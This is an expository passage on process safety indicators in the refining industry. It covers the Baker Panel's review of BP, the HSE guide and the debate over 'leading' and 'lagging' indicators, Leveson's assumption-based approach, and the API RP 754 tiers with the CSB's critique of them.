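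In mid-2003 BP's central safety staff told the board committee that they would monitor two process safety indicators: the percentage of planned inspections that were overdue and the number of losses of containment. The Panel found neither indicator in the following year's report, and it found no discussion of BP's performance on them in the later reports it read. The reports still included injury rates. The Panel did not establish why the two indicators were missing.

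That report did say that major incidents involving equipment failure had fallen across the company, from 63 in 2002 to 37 in 2003. The Panel objected that process accidents are too infrequent for yearly trends to mean much. This is true of a single refinery but less convincing for a total of this size. If the incidents were independent and the underlying risk had not changed, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Incomplete reporting is a better reason to distrust the figures, and so is the possibility that a fall across the company can hide a rise at one site.

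### Recommendations and BP's response

In one of its ten recommendations, the Panel asked BP to adopt a set of leading and lagging process safety indicators that refinery managers, executives and the board would all use. It also asked BP to help regulators, unions and other companies agree on common indicators for the industry. The Panel thought BP had enough expertise and published guidance to design its own indicators in the meantime.

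The Panel also recommended holding managers at every level accountable for process safety. BP had kept leaks and overdue inspections out of its managers' performance contracts. The Panel suggested that the board follow a set of British principles, under which directors would set process safety targets and link senior executives' incentives to both leading and lagging indicators. Such links would make accurate counting even more important. At Carson, for instance, a bonus for closing actions would have rewarded people for writing plans.

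The Panel also told the board to check that BP carried out the recommendations. The board was to hire an independent monitor, who would report to it every year for at least five years, and to publish its own reports on BP's progress and process safety performance.

In 2006, before the report came out, BP's board committee began to follow six process safety measures. Three were leading indicators: overdue inspections and tests, the completion of studies of major accident risks, and the closure of the recommendations from those studies. The three lagging indicators were uncontrolled releases and the numbers of major and high-potential incidents involving equipment failure. But BP defined overdue inspections by each site's own inspection plan. That definition alone would not stop one site from counting pipes while another counted points.

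BP also set up a new audit group, independent of the refineries' managers, and planned to recruit about half its auditors from outside the company. The group's auditors were to spend ten days on site, up from a working week, and verify that refineries had completed their corrective actions. Collecting data for the indicators was still difficult. Texas City's operations manager told the Panel that she had drawn up her own list of indicators in 2005 but had to phone or email the heads of individual units to get the numbers.

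### The report's influence

In April 2007 the Department of Energy (2007), which oversees American nuclear sites and laboratories, sent its staff and contractors a two-page summary of the panel's findings. The department told them that they had faced conditions similar to those that led to the Texas City disaster and needed to learn from the review.

A 2009 survey by Rodríguez and colleagues is the best evidence of how the industry received the report. Among respondents who had read at least some of it, 73% considered it important or extremely important for the future of safety in chemical processing, and 63% thought that at least three quarters of its findings applied to other plants. But 63% also said they were already well aware of the difference between personal and process safety. The report may have done less to change specialists' minds than to give them an authoritative text to show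 their managers.

The Panel published its questionnaire so that other companies could use it, but only 39% of the report's readers who answered a survey for a company in the industry said their company had used any of the questions. Another 35% said it had not, and the rest did not know. The survey probably overstates the report's influence, because the respondents were the 8% of subscribers to a process safety mailing list who chose to reply. The researchers did not ask whether companies had changed their indicators or had fewer accidents.

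Rodríguez and colleagues concluded that organisations were not learning enough from disasters, and cited BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010 as an example. The spill is a reason to doubt that the lessons had spread throughout BP, but it is weak evidence about whether the five refineries had become safer, because it came from an offshore well and the Panel had reviewed only refineries.

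## The British guide of 2006 and the dispute over "leading" and "lagging"

After investigating the accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommended that companies develop performance indicators for major hazards. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), which HSE wrote with the Chemical Industries Association, a trade body, explains how to choose them. Companies don't have to follow the guide, but the Baker Panel cited it a year later, and Whewell (2012) called it "definitive" in *Performance Indicators in major hazard industries*, written for a CSB hearing in Houston. HSE still offers it as a free download.

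The guide's main innovation was to give each important safeguard its own leading and lagging indicators. Hopkins soon pointed out that HSE had used the two terms inconsistently, and researchers have argued about them ever since.

### From a hazard to a pair of indicators

HSE begins by observing that safeguards deteriorate over time and that managers are often surprised to learn this from an accident. Audits may be too infrequent to catch a rapid decline, and some only check that the right procedures exist. Indicators are meant to reveal deterioration between audits.

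The method has six steps:

1. Appoint someone to lead the work, and involve the senior managers who will use the results.
2. Decide which part of the business to cover, and list what could go wrong there and why.
3. List the safeguards against each hazard, describe what each one should achieve, and choose a lagging indicator that shows when it has not done so.
4. Pick out the parts of each safeguard that matter most, and choose leading indicators that show whether they are working as intended. Set a tolerance for each.
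5. Collect the figures and report them, preferably on a single sheet.
6. Review the results regularly, and every few years review the indicators themselves.

The guide's safeguards include "inspection and maintenance" and "staff competence" as well as alarms. People set the lagging indicator first because they can't tell which activities matter until they have agreed what the safeguard is for. If the purpose of maintenance is to stop critical equipment from wearing out and failing, the lagging indicator counts such failures. A leading indicator might be the share of critical equipment that staff inspect on schedule.

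A tolerance is the point at which senior managers must hear about a problem. They can set it at zero, so that they hear about even one overdue repair, or allow some delay. HSE wants the management team, not the person responsible for the work, to set the tolerance, so that managers decide when they will step in. Someone must then follow up every breach and investigate every failure that the lagging indicator records. Texas City's 90% target for its action closure rate was much like a tolerance, but its managers did too little when the rate fell to 79%.

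HSE also suggests a way to report results up through a company. Each unit's indicators are green, yellow or red, and a site turns red if any of its units is red. The same rule applies to the whole company, so an average could not hide a bad refinery, as it hid Toledo in BP's summaries. But a large company would nearly always be red. If each of 50 units independently has a 5% chance of being red in a given month, the chance that at least one is red is 92%. As an alternative, HSE lets managers give more weight to the safeguards that matter most at each unit.

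### The tank farm's alarms

The guide works through an invented site with two tank farms, each containing 80 tanks of liquids such as petrol, styrene and sulphuric acid. Ships unload at a jetty, pipelines carry the liquid to the tanks, and lorry drivers fill their own vehicles. One of the hazards is overfilling, which could result from poor communication, broken instruments or sending liquid to the wrong tank. Four safeguards protect against it: competent staff, operating procedures, communication, and instruments and alarms. For the last of these, HSE makes the following choices:

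| | Instruments and alarms |
|---|---|
| **Desired outcome** | They correctly show when conditions go beyond safe limits |
| **Lagging indicator** | Number of critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, in use or during testing |
| **Leading indicators** | Share of tests done on schedule; share of repairs to faulty instruments and alarms done on schedule |

HSE considered counting tank overflows caused by failed alarms, but rejected this because the broader count of failures already includes them. The broader count should also give an earlier warning, since an alarm can fail several tests before anyone relies on it to stop a spill.

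After the same exercise for the other safeguards, the site has 24 indicators, nine lagging and 15 leading. That is a lot, and the guide warns managers against collecting too many, but these cover a whole site and HSE had rejected many other candidates. For example, it rejected the share of emergency exercises held on schedule because that would not show whether the emergency arrangements worked. It preferred the share of shutdown systems that worked when tested and the share of staff who took the correct action.

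HSE calls the pairing of leading and lagging indicators "dual assurance". If staff test the alarms on time and few alarms fail, managers have two reasons for confidence. But these reasons are not independent, because a broken alarm can go unrecorded if nobody tests it. At Texas City, a supervisor signed for alarm tests that technicians had not finished, and a high-level alarm on the tower failed unnoticed. The signed tests would have counted as complete in the leading indicator, and the broken alarm would not have appeared in the lagging indicator until the tower overflowed.

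### When the two indicators disagree

According to HSE, if the leading indicators are on target but the lagging indicator is poor, the safeguard is probably ineffective, because the equipment is still failing even though staff are doing the planned work. HSE calls this "doing the wrong thing". Staff may instead be doing the right thing badly, for example by testing alarms too quickly to notice faults.

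In the opposite case, the leading indicator is poor but the lagging one is satisfactory. HSE thinks this probably means the company is "measuring in the wrong place". In its example, the company measures how many people have completed induction training, when safety depends more on whether they can do a particular task.

This second piece of advice is risky because a leading indicator is supposed to get worse before the lagging one does. Suppose a site should test 200 alarms every quarter, and 5% of them are faulty. If staff test them all, they find ten faults. If they fall behind and test only 140, they find about seven. The leading indicator has fallen to 70%, but the lagging indicator, a count of failures, has improved. A manager who followed HSE's advice too literally might conclude that punctual testing was unimportant and stop measuring it. Dividing faults by tests removes the false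 improvement, since the failure rate is 5% in both cases, but it doesn't reveal any faults in the 60 untested alarms.

### Three kinds of measure and two labels

Doubts about the guide's terms arose almost at once. When Ian Travers of HSE presented the guide to safety professionals in February 2007, he used an analogy in which arriving late for a meeting is a lagging indicator of failure and arriving on time may be a leading indicator. Brazier (2007), in *Leading indicators of safety performance*, was not convinced that arriving on time was a true indicator. He thought it would be more useful to know how fast the person had driven, because someone can arrive on time by speeding.

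Three months later Hopkins released the first version of *Thinking about process safety indicators* as a working paper. He noticed that the guide contained three kinds of measure but had only two names for them. An activity measure shows how much safety work staff did on time. A test-failure measure shows how often safeguards fail when staff deliberately test them, and a failure-in-use measure shows how often they fail in normal operation. HSE sorted these in three different ways:

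| | Example | HSE's definition | Most of HSE's examples | HSE's alarm example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity measure** | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| **Test-failure measure** | Share of alarms that fail when tested | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| **Failure-in-use measure** | Number of alarms that fail in operation | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

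HSE defined a leading indicator as one that reveals weaknesses staff find during routine checks, and a lagging indicator as one that reveals weaknesses after something goes wrong. This leaves out activity measures, such as the share of tests done on time, because they don't show what the tests found. Yet many of the guide's leading indicators are activity measures. In the alarm example, HSE combined failures in use with failures during testing and called both lagging. Hopkins could see the logic, because either kind of failure shows that the plant has been running with a defective safeguard, but under HSE's definition failures found during testing should be leading.

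HSE also made opposite choices for different safeguards in the guide. For maintenance, it rejected the share of inspections done on schedule and chose the share of equipment that worked properly when inspected, which it considered much closer to the desired outcome. For alarms, it kept the share of tests done on schedule and rejected the share of alarms that went off at the right point.

Hopkins found similar inconsistencies in the Baker Panel's report. The Panel first described lagging indicators as measures of harm, such as process-related injuries and damage, but then included leaks and failed alarms, which may harm nobody. Its examples of routine monitoring all measured activity, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection. Hopkins thought a company also needed to measure what inspections found, because a refinery can fall behind on inspections while its equipment is sound,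 or inspect everything on time and find many faults.

He did not think it was worth defining the two words exactly. He thought the important thing was to measure how well the safeguards were working, and the companies he had studied did so without worrying about the labels. The labels can still do harm if someone treats them as instructions. A manager whose head office asks for more leading indicators could comply by adding only activity measures, which make up at least eight of the 15 leading indicators in HSE's example. Those would show the manager whether work was being done on schedule, but little about whether the alarms worked.

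### Which events are frequent enough to count

Hopkins did think some measures were better than others. He preferred failures in use, because each one means a potential accident has already got past at least one safeguard. He wrote that well over 10,000 miners a year were dying in Chinese coal mines. If the mines held more safety audits but the death rate stayed the same, nobody would conclude that safety had improved, whatever the leading indicators showed.

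Where such failures are too rare to give a rate, his rule is to measure earlier events in the chain, but only the nearest ones that happen often enough to give one. BP's internal investigation of Texas City similarly recommended leading indicators, or at least lagging indicators of relevant incidents that happen more often than disasters.

Texas City's losses of containment show how much the number of events matters. They rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If leaks happened independently and the underlying rate did not change, the difference between the two years would have a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about √(399 + 607), or 32. The actual difference was 208, more than six standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a billion comparisons.

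Leaks are not fully independent, since one badly corroded pipe may cause several. But even if leaks always came in groups of four, which would double the standard deviation to 63, the rise would still be more than three standard deviations. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, though better reporting could account for some of the increase.

The same percentage rise would be much weaker evidence of a real change at a refinery with few leaks. Carson recorded 17 in 2005. A 52% increase would bring this to 26, a difference of only 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The count would have to reach about 31 in a year for the difference to exceed two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a change seriously. A manager there who wanted an earlier warning would need to count something that happens more often than leaks.

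Disasters are far too rare to show within a few years whether risk has risen. If a refinery has one every 30 years on average, it has a 90% chance of going three years without one. If neglect doubles the risk, the chance is still 82%. Someone who initially put the probability that the risk had doubled at 50% should lower it only to about 48% after three years without a disaster. It would take 69 years without a disaster to make the lower risk ten times as likely as the higher one.

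For many safeguards, even failures in use are too rare to count. A high-level alarm on a tank is needed only when someone overfills the tank. If that happens twice a year and the alarm fails one time in ten, it will fail in use about once every five years. If staff test it every month, they will find a fault about once every ten months. Hopkins's rule therefore means counting test failures for most emergency equipment, and using activity measures only where failures are too rare to count both in use and in tests.

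The rule has a drawback. Events further upstream are easier to count, but many of them would never have led to a disaster, so even a statistically clear change in their number may be weak evidence about the risk of an explosion. Hopkins's advice to move upstream no further than necessary limits this problem, but following it doesn't establish how closely any particular count is related to major accidents.

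### When pay depends on the numbers

The Baker Panel wanted refinery managers' pay to depend partly on process safety indicators. Hopkins agreed and thought even a small bonus could have a large effect. Safety made up only 10% of the staff bonus at Texas City, yet the refinery reported very few injuries. This is weak evidence, because the reported injury rate may have been low for other reasons, including fear of reporting injuries. Hopkins also suggested that a bonus works as public praise. He expected this to be its main effect on senior executives, whose shares may earn them far more than any safety bonus.

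He warned, however, that once a number has consequences, people have a reason to improve the number instead of the thing it measures. Activity measures are especially easy to improve this way because people can do more of an activity by doing it worse. A manager whose pay depends on how many staff receive training can shorten the course, and one whose pay depends on closing audit actions can accept poorer repairs. Both can do this without lying, and may believe they are being efficient. At Cherry Point, for example, staff had closed the action on firefighting water systems without finishing the tests.

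Hopkins thought failure rates were safer in this respect, because understating them takes some dishonesty. This is probably true when several people see a pump stop working. But a count of failures can also fall because of how staff classify events, or because they look less hard for faults. Staff at Texas City recorded several dangerous vapour releases as environmental matters, and they could have done so honestly.

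Failure counts therefore need careful definitions. The Baker Panel's proposed definition of a fire included soot inside a distillation tower, a short circuit in a 120-volt switch and a burning vehicle parked beside a unit, but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin. Without such a list, two refineries with the same fires could report different totals and pay different bonuses.

Hopkins wanted companies to keep activity measures. When a result is poor, he wrote, managers should first find out why, since the staff may not have the resources to do the work. A penalty would only encourage them to do it badly. He also suggested that each senior manager's pay should depend on something the manager can influence. A head of personnel can't do much about gas leaks but can make sure critical jobs are filled. The goal need not be a number. At one company he studied, the chief executive set several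 objectives for each senior manager and rated how well the manager had met them on a four-point scale.

### The replies to Hopkins

In 2009 *Safety Science* published Hopkins's paper in a special issue with more than 20 contributions from academics and practitioners. *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) divides the contributors into two camps. Urban Kjellén, Johnny Dyreborg and Patrick Hudson wanted to keep the distinction but disagreed about what it meant. David Woods and John Wreathall thought there were more important things to discuss, and Wreathall called his reply "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!" Gerard Zwetsloot was more interested in whether indicators helped organisations to learn.

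Mazri recounts that Hopkins, in *Reply to comments* (2009), sorted the contributors' definitions into two groups. Some used "leading" and "lagging" in an absolute sense. They put the loss of containment in the middle of a diagram, between its causes and its consequences, and looked for leading indicators among the causes and lagging ones among the consequences. Others followed HSE and used the words relative to a particular safeguard. A failed alarm is a leading indicator in the first sense, because nothing has leaked yet, but in the second it is a lagging indicator of how well staff maintain alarms.

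Hopkins found that people who used the absolute sense could not agree where to draw the line, and that in the relative sense the same indicator could be leading or lagging depending on the circumstances. Asking "leading relative to which safeguard?" would clear up many of the misunderstandings, but it would not settle how to classify a failed test, since HSE gave two answers for a single safeguard.

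Mazri adds a third usage, in which leading indicators track changes in an organisation that could make it safer or more dangerous. He traces the confusion to economics, from which safety researchers borrowed the terms. Economists use leading indicators to anticipate turning points, such as the start of a recession, and they broadly agree on what a turning point is. In safety, a turning point might be a leak, the decline of a safeguard or a change in how people work, depending on one's theory of accidents. Mazri concludes that an indicator is leading or lagging only because of how someone uses it. For example, a company that trains workers to recognise process incidents could treat the number they report as a lagging indicator of the training.

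He still sees an advantage in HSE's approach. A long chain of events may separate an overdue inspection from an explosion, so it is hard to show that one led to the other. The step from an overdue alarm test to a failed alarm is much shorter, and managers can check whether better testing leads to fewer failures. But HSE looks at each safeguard separately and ignores how they affect one another. A staffing cut might slightly weaken maintenance, communication and emergency response at the same time. Each could stay within its tolerance while the chance of all three failing together rose considerably.

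Mazri proposes instead to classify indicators by their method of calculation, the theory of accidents behind them and their purpose. This is more a list of considerations than a finished classification, and it would be harder to explain to a refinery manager than "leading" and "lagging".

The debate has had little effect outside universities. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* (Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues, 2016) found that researchers questioned the distinction and that nobody had yet found a "silver bullet" among the indicators. In a later review, Swuste and colleagues reported that the professional literature still divided indicators into leading and lagging.

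Companies can choose sensible indicators without settling the argument. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, asks for three things, none of which refers to leading or lagging: a causal link between the indicator and something that could create a risk, an action people can take in response, and measurements frequent enough to show a trend.

### Leveson's assumptions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps the term "leading indicator" but gives it a different meaning. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015), based on research partly funded by BP, she argues that decades of searching for industry-wide indicators have produced little progress. She criticises most existing guidance, including HSE's, for assuming that accidents result from a chain of failures. She thinks accidents can also result from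 parts that all work as designed but interact dangerously, or from managers and operators who misunderstand the state of the plant.

Every design depends on assumptions about the equipment, the people who will use it and the conditions around it. Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning that one of these assumptions has become false or dangerously weak. She adapted the idea from a planning method that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for the US Army.

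Her main example is a device that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers required it to handle two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that commercial aircraft flew no faster than 600. They also assumed that, for 20 years from 1990, there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. All other aircraft had to carry a working transponder, a radio that reports their position, because the device can't detect those without one. An aviation authority can check each assumption against current traffic and new types of aircraft without waiting for a near miss, or even for a part to fail.

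The company should also decide in advance what to do about each assumption. Leveson distinguishes actions that keep an assumption true, such as an interlock that forces operators to do two steps in the right order, from preparations in case the assumption fails. She also recommends identifying "signposts", foreseeable changes such as new construction that should trigger a planned review. To catch changes that nobody foresaw, someone has to keep checking whether the assumptions still hold.

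The 1984 toxic gas release at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial disasters in history, shows why checking a safety assumption can be better than counting failures. The plant's safety depended on a refrigeration unit that kept a reactive chemical cool. Staff turned the unit off, probably to save money, and then raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. A count of high-temperature alarms might therefore have looked reassuring, but checking whether the refrigeration was on would have revealed the problem.

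Texas City's tower also depended on the assumption that operators would keep the liquid within the range of the level instrument. If the engineers had written this assumption down, they would have had a reason to set the upper limit that BP's monitoring software lacked.

Leveson selects assumptions by asking whether they could plausibly fail during the life of the system, without estimating how likely this is. She distrusts such estimates because they have often been badly wrong. Boeing assumed that the batteries on its 787 would have a certain kind of failure once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the expected rate.

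Her approach makes it harder to dismiss a danger as too unlikely, but it can produce a very long list. She wants the list to be complete and to contain nothing unnecessary, and a refinery's engineers could argue for months about whether they had achieved either. Her approach also still relies partly on judgements of likelihood. She accepts that designers can ignore the chance of a meteorite hitting an aircraft, and she acknowledges that plausibility is arguably a stand-in for likelihood. Deciding what is plausible may be easier than choosing between one in a million and one in a billion, but people under pressure to cut costs can misjudge plausibility too.

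HSE's guide has a milder version of the same idea. In its sixth step, managers reconsider their indicators every few years, in case the plant has changed or the site has lost experienced staff. Leveson would have the change itself trigger the review. At Texas City, cutting the training department from 28 people to eight could have been a signpost, requiring managers to ask whether operators could still do what the plant's designers had expected of them.

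## The American four-tier standard

HSE's guide lets each site choose its own indicators, so the results can't show whether one refinery is safer than another. In March 2007 the CSB asked for an American standard that would allow such comparisons. It wanted the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil and gas industry's trade association, to write it with the United Steelworkers, the industry's main union. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the standard was to include leading and lagging indicators for nationwide public reporting, as well as indicators for individual sites. The CSB also wanted government, scientists, and environmental and public interest groups on the drafting committee.

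API published Recommended Practice 754 in April 2010, eight months after the union walked out. The committee drew on definitions from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a corporate membership organization that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded in 1985. CCPS had published its own guide in December 2007 and later revised it so that companies would classify an accident the same way under either document. Companies adopt both documents voluntarily.

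API revised the standard in 2016 and 2021. API (2026) announced a fourth edition on 6 August 2026. It raises the cost thresholds in line with inflation and refines the guidance on fires, explosions and releases that don't ignite. The thresholds below come from the third edition, which API used for its 2025 figures.

### The four tiers

| | What it counts | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1** | Losses of containment with the most serious consequences | Public reporting |
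| **Tier 2** | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | Public reporting |
| **Tier 3** | Challenges to safeguards, such as a relief valve opening | Internal |
| **Tier 4** | Upkeep of the management system, such as overdue audit actions | Internal |

The tiers form a triangle like Heinrich's, with Tier 1 at the top, but they leave out slips and falls unless these happen during a release or the response to one. This keeps minor injuries such as twisted ankles from being counted with explosions, but it doesn't establish whether events in the lower tiers predict those in the upper ones.

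API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) gives the criteria for the upper two. A loss of containment belongs in Tier 1 if at least one of these things happens:

- A worker dies or misses work through injury, or a member of the public dies or needs admission to hospital.
- Officials tell the community to evacuate or shelter indoors.
- A fire or explosion does at least $100,000 of direct damage.
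- At least a threshold quantity escapes within an hour.

Tier 2 covers less serious events, such as a recordable injury, a fire that does at least $2,500 of damage, or a smaller release. The quantities depend on how dangerous the material is. These are the outdoor thresholds for three of the eight categories:

| Material | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic gases and vapours | 5 kg | 0.5 kg |
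| Flammable gases | 500 kg | 50 kg |
| Petrol and similar liquids | 1,000 kg or 7 barrels | 100 kg or 0.7 barrels |

Indoors, where vapour can build up and people have fewer ways out, the Tier 1 thresholds are a tenth of the outdoor values and the Tier 2 thresholds are half.

CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018) applies these rules to a leak of ten barrels of petrol, about 1,400 kg, from a pipe. If it all escapes within an hour, the leak is a Tier 1 event, even if nobody gets hurt and nothing catches fire. If the same ten barrels drip out steadily over two weeks, only about 0.03 barrels escape in any hour. That is far below the Tier 2 threshold, so the leak counts in neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, although the company may record it in Tier 3. The one-hour rule is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, because a fast leak is more likely to form a cloud that can ignite. It is a much weaker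 measure of the plant's condition, since both leaks could come from equally corroded pipes.

A release through a relief valve counts only if it exceeds the threshold quantity and also has a consequence, such as liquid raining down or vapour reaching a place where it could hurt someone. The vapour clouds that Texas City's staff recorded as environmental releases would have counted if they were large enough.

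### Challenges and upkeep

Tier 3 covers events that got past some safeguards, or tested them, without causing enough harm to count in the upper tiers. Examples include small leaks, a relief valve opening, equipment running outside its safe limits, and an inspection that finds a pipe wall too thin. CCPS also includes faults that staff discover before anyone needs the equipment, such as an emergency vent completely blocked with rust. Tier 3 therefore combines what Hopkins called test failures and failures in use with cases where the safeguard worked.

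Tier 3 counts can only be as good as the limits behind them. For instance, overfilling the tower at Texas City would not have counted as running outside its safe limits, because nobody had set an upper limit. Counts also depend on people's willingness to report. CCPS notes that near-miss reports often rise when a company starts a reporting programme, and considers this a good sign. But it also treats a rising number of near misses as a warning of something worse. A manager would need other evidence to tell whether a rise reflects better reporting or growing danger.

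Tier 4 measures whether people keep up the work that maintains the safeguards, including training, inspections, procedures and corrective actions. CCPS recommends that each company choose the few measures that matter most at its own sites, because there are too many possible measures to collect all of them.

### Rates and severity

To compare companies of different sizes, API uses the same calculation as for the injury rate:

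event rate = Tier 1 events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Companies calculate a separate rate for Tier 2. Both the hours and the events include contractors, who may make up half the workforce. The deaths at Texas City would therefore have counted towards the refinery's record.

Hours worked are an odd measure of a plant's exposure to leaks. If a refinery lays off a fifth of its workers and has the same number of leaks, its rate rises by a quarter. API considered alternatives such as the amount of material processed, but chose hours because companies already had the figures and could use them at many kinds of site. It excludes hours spent on major construction because they could make a refinery look safer without any drop in leaks.

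The basic rate counts every Tier 1 event equally, much as the injury rate counts injuries. CCPS therefore also scores each event in five categories: harm to people, fire damage, quantity released, effects on the community and environmental damage. An event gets 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each category that applies, for a maximum of 135. The ten-barrel leak would score one point if the petrol escaped any secondary containment, such as a wall around a tank. Texas City would have scored 27 points for harm to people, as would an explosion that killed two workers.

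Suppose a refinery has two Tier 1 events in 4 million hours, for an event rate of 0.1. If each event scores one point, the severity rate is also 0.1. If one scores 27 and the other scores one, the severity rate is 1.4. The third edition made this scoring mandatory, but API's annual summary of refinery events still gives only event counts and rates.

### Why the lower tiers aren't comparable

API gave the upper tiers precise definitions so that a leak in Texas would count the same way as one in Ohio. It left the lower tiers to each site because the right measures depend on the site's equipment and hazards. CCPS says these lower-tier measures are too specific to each facility for comparisons between companies.

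This is a sensible reason not to impose one list on everyone, but some lower-tier measures could have common definitions. BP's refineries, for instance, could all have counted overdue pipe inspections the same way. CCPS solved a similar problem for thin pipe walls by telling companies to record one event per pipe circuit, however many measurements fail.

In 2025, 92 American refineries reported 259 Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, less than half the number of leaks that Texas City alone recorded in 2004. Most of Texas City's leaks were therefore probably too small for Tier 1 or Tier 2. The leak count gave the clearest statistical warning there, but today it would probably consist mainly of Tier 3 events. Companies don't have to define those events in the same way or publish them.

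### What companies chose to measure

CCPS's *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, from about 2013, shows what companies did with this freedom. Of the 43 that responded, 41 used leading indicators, and the number ranged from three to 28 per company. Some were much more popular than others:

| Indicator | Companies using it |
|---|---|
| Overdue actions from audits | 34 |
| Overdue actions from hazard studies | 33 |
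| Inspections of critical equipment done on time | 31 |
| Actions from incident investigations closed | 29 |
| Demands on safety systems | 27 |
| Inspections or tests that found equipment outside acceptable limits | 18 |
| Time spent running with failed safety-critical equipment | 7 |

The four most popular indicators all measure activity. They are easy to collect, but staff can satisfy them on paper, as they did at Cherry Point and Carson. Only seven companies measured how long they ran their plants with broken safety equipment, which is much closer to what a manager needs to know.

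CCPS asked which indicators worked best, and 31 member companies replied. They favoured following up corrective actions, reporting near misses and challenges to safety systems, and showing senior managers a few relevant measures. These are the opinions of members who chose to reply, and CCPS did not check them against accident records. It acknowledged that the industry was still "experimenting and discovering".

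Companies had also discarded some measures they felt did not improve performance, including maintenance costs, the number of audit findings and the average time to investigate an incident. Some had dropped measures of fatigue, while others were considering adding them. Several companies struggled with computer systems designed to track injuries, and a few said a history of discipline at some sites may have discouraged reporting.

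### The union's departure

The United Steelworkers left the drafting committee on 4 August 2009. Dittrick (2009), in *USW withdraws from refinery safety talks with API*, reported the union's complaint that 22 oil companies had one vote each while its side had three votes in all. The union also objected that API had excluded environmental and public interest groups. It wanted companies to report all safety failures publicly so that people living near refineries would know about them.

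API replied that the committee was following the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), as the CSB had asked, and that ANSI had found no deficiencies. Occupational Health & Safety's *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard* (2009) quotes API as saying it had repeatedly asked the union to send more representatives. API also accused the union of using the talks to advance its bargaining position, citing a demand for a numerical target on unfilled shifts. That demand belonged to a separate standard on fatigue that the two sides were negotiating at the same time.

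In *Leading and Lagging Indicator Metrics*, Nibarger (2012) argued on behalf of the union that giving each attendee a vote favours whoever can afford to send the most people, although extra seats might have improved the balance. API had described its committees as including government and academics as well as industry and labour, but the CSB found that the committee had no regulators, environmental groups, community leaders, or specialists in statistics or epidemiology.

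The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) records that the union took part in 10 of 11 meetings and calls over about two years before it left. The CSB therefore closed the union's half of the recommendation as acceptably completed.

### The CSB's verdict

In June 2012 the CSB's board voted two to one to call API's response acceptable but unfinished. The board welcomed the framework and the inclusion of contractors, but thought the standard fell short in many important respects. In particular, an individual site would have too few Tier 1 and Tier 2 events to show whether it was getting safer.

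Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, presented the statistical case at a public hearing. A contractor had estimated that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two Tier 1 events a year, and about 80% of American refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees. At many sites, the event rate would have to at least double before anyone could reliably detect the change.

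Recent figures support the estimate. At the average rate for 2021–2025, a refinery with 1,000 full-time workers would have about two Tier 1 events every three years and a 52% chance of going a year without one. If neglect doubled the rate, that chance would still be 27%, so a year without a Tier 1 event is weak evidence that the refinery is well run.

The CSB and the union also objected to what the upper tiers leave out. Nibarger gave the example of Texas City, where BP sent more than 500,000 pounds of hydrocarbons to a flare over 40 days in 2010. That averages about 535 pounds an hour, nearly five times the Tier 2 threshold for flammable gas. The release did not count because the flare burned the gas and none of the listed consequences followed. Most of the committee thought the system had worked as designed. The union replied that a flare is the last line of defence, needed only after several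 other things have gone wrong.

Both descriptions can be true, because a working flare prevents an explosion, while heavy flaring still suggests trouble upstream. The standard lets companies count such events in Tier 3, so in practice the disagreement is over whether to tell the public about them.

In October 2022 the CSB closed API's half of the recommendation as an "acceptable alternative". The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) credits the third edition with mandatory severity scoring and more detailed categories of causes. It notes that the drafting committee still lacked the diverse membership the CSB wanted, but that API had invited broad participation and could not force anyone to join. It does not revisit the problem of too few events. The CSB also did not get leading indicators, in the usual sense, for national reporting, since the public tiers count only losses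 of containment. CCPS calls Tier 2 events leading indicators of Tier 1 events, but only in the relative sense that caused so much confusion over HSE's guide.

### What the public can see

Companies that follow the standard must report their Tier 1 and Tier 2 events publicly, but they don't have to name the refinery. API's annual report combines all participating refineries into national totals, so someone living near a refinery can't use the report to tell whether that refinery leaks more than others.

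Nibarger attributed this to companies' worries about their image. He quoted an early draft warning that national transparency could "name & shame" companies and discourage them from taking part. He also reported a concern that the public didn't know enough to use the information. The worry about naming and shaming has some basis, because participation is voluntary and a manager whose refinery appears in a public ranking has more reason to estimate a spill at six barrels instead of seven.

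Because a single site has few events each year, its figures are better published as totals over several years than kept private. At recent average rates, a refinery with 1,000 workers would have about 11 Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in five years. One with twice the average rate would have about 23, a difference that chance would seldom produce. Five-year totals would be too slow to show a sudden decline in safety, but neighbours and regulators could use them to see which refineries leaked unusually often.

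### Fifteen years of figures

API has published national totals for refineries since 2011. The 92 refineries that took part in 2025 represent 94% of American refining capacity.

| Year | Refineries | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 78 | 106 | 0.0749 | 315 | 0.2226 |
| 2015 | 95 | 147 | 0.0952 | 290 | 0.1878 |
| 2016 | 96 | 84 | 0.0548 | 260 | 0.1695 |
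| 2018 | 100 | 91 | 0.0560 | 281 | 0.1728 |
| 2020 | 101 | 85 | 0.0612 | 182 | 0.1311 |
| 2024 | 94 | 90 | 0.0654 | 234 | 0.1699 |
| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.0574 | 182 | 0.1356 |

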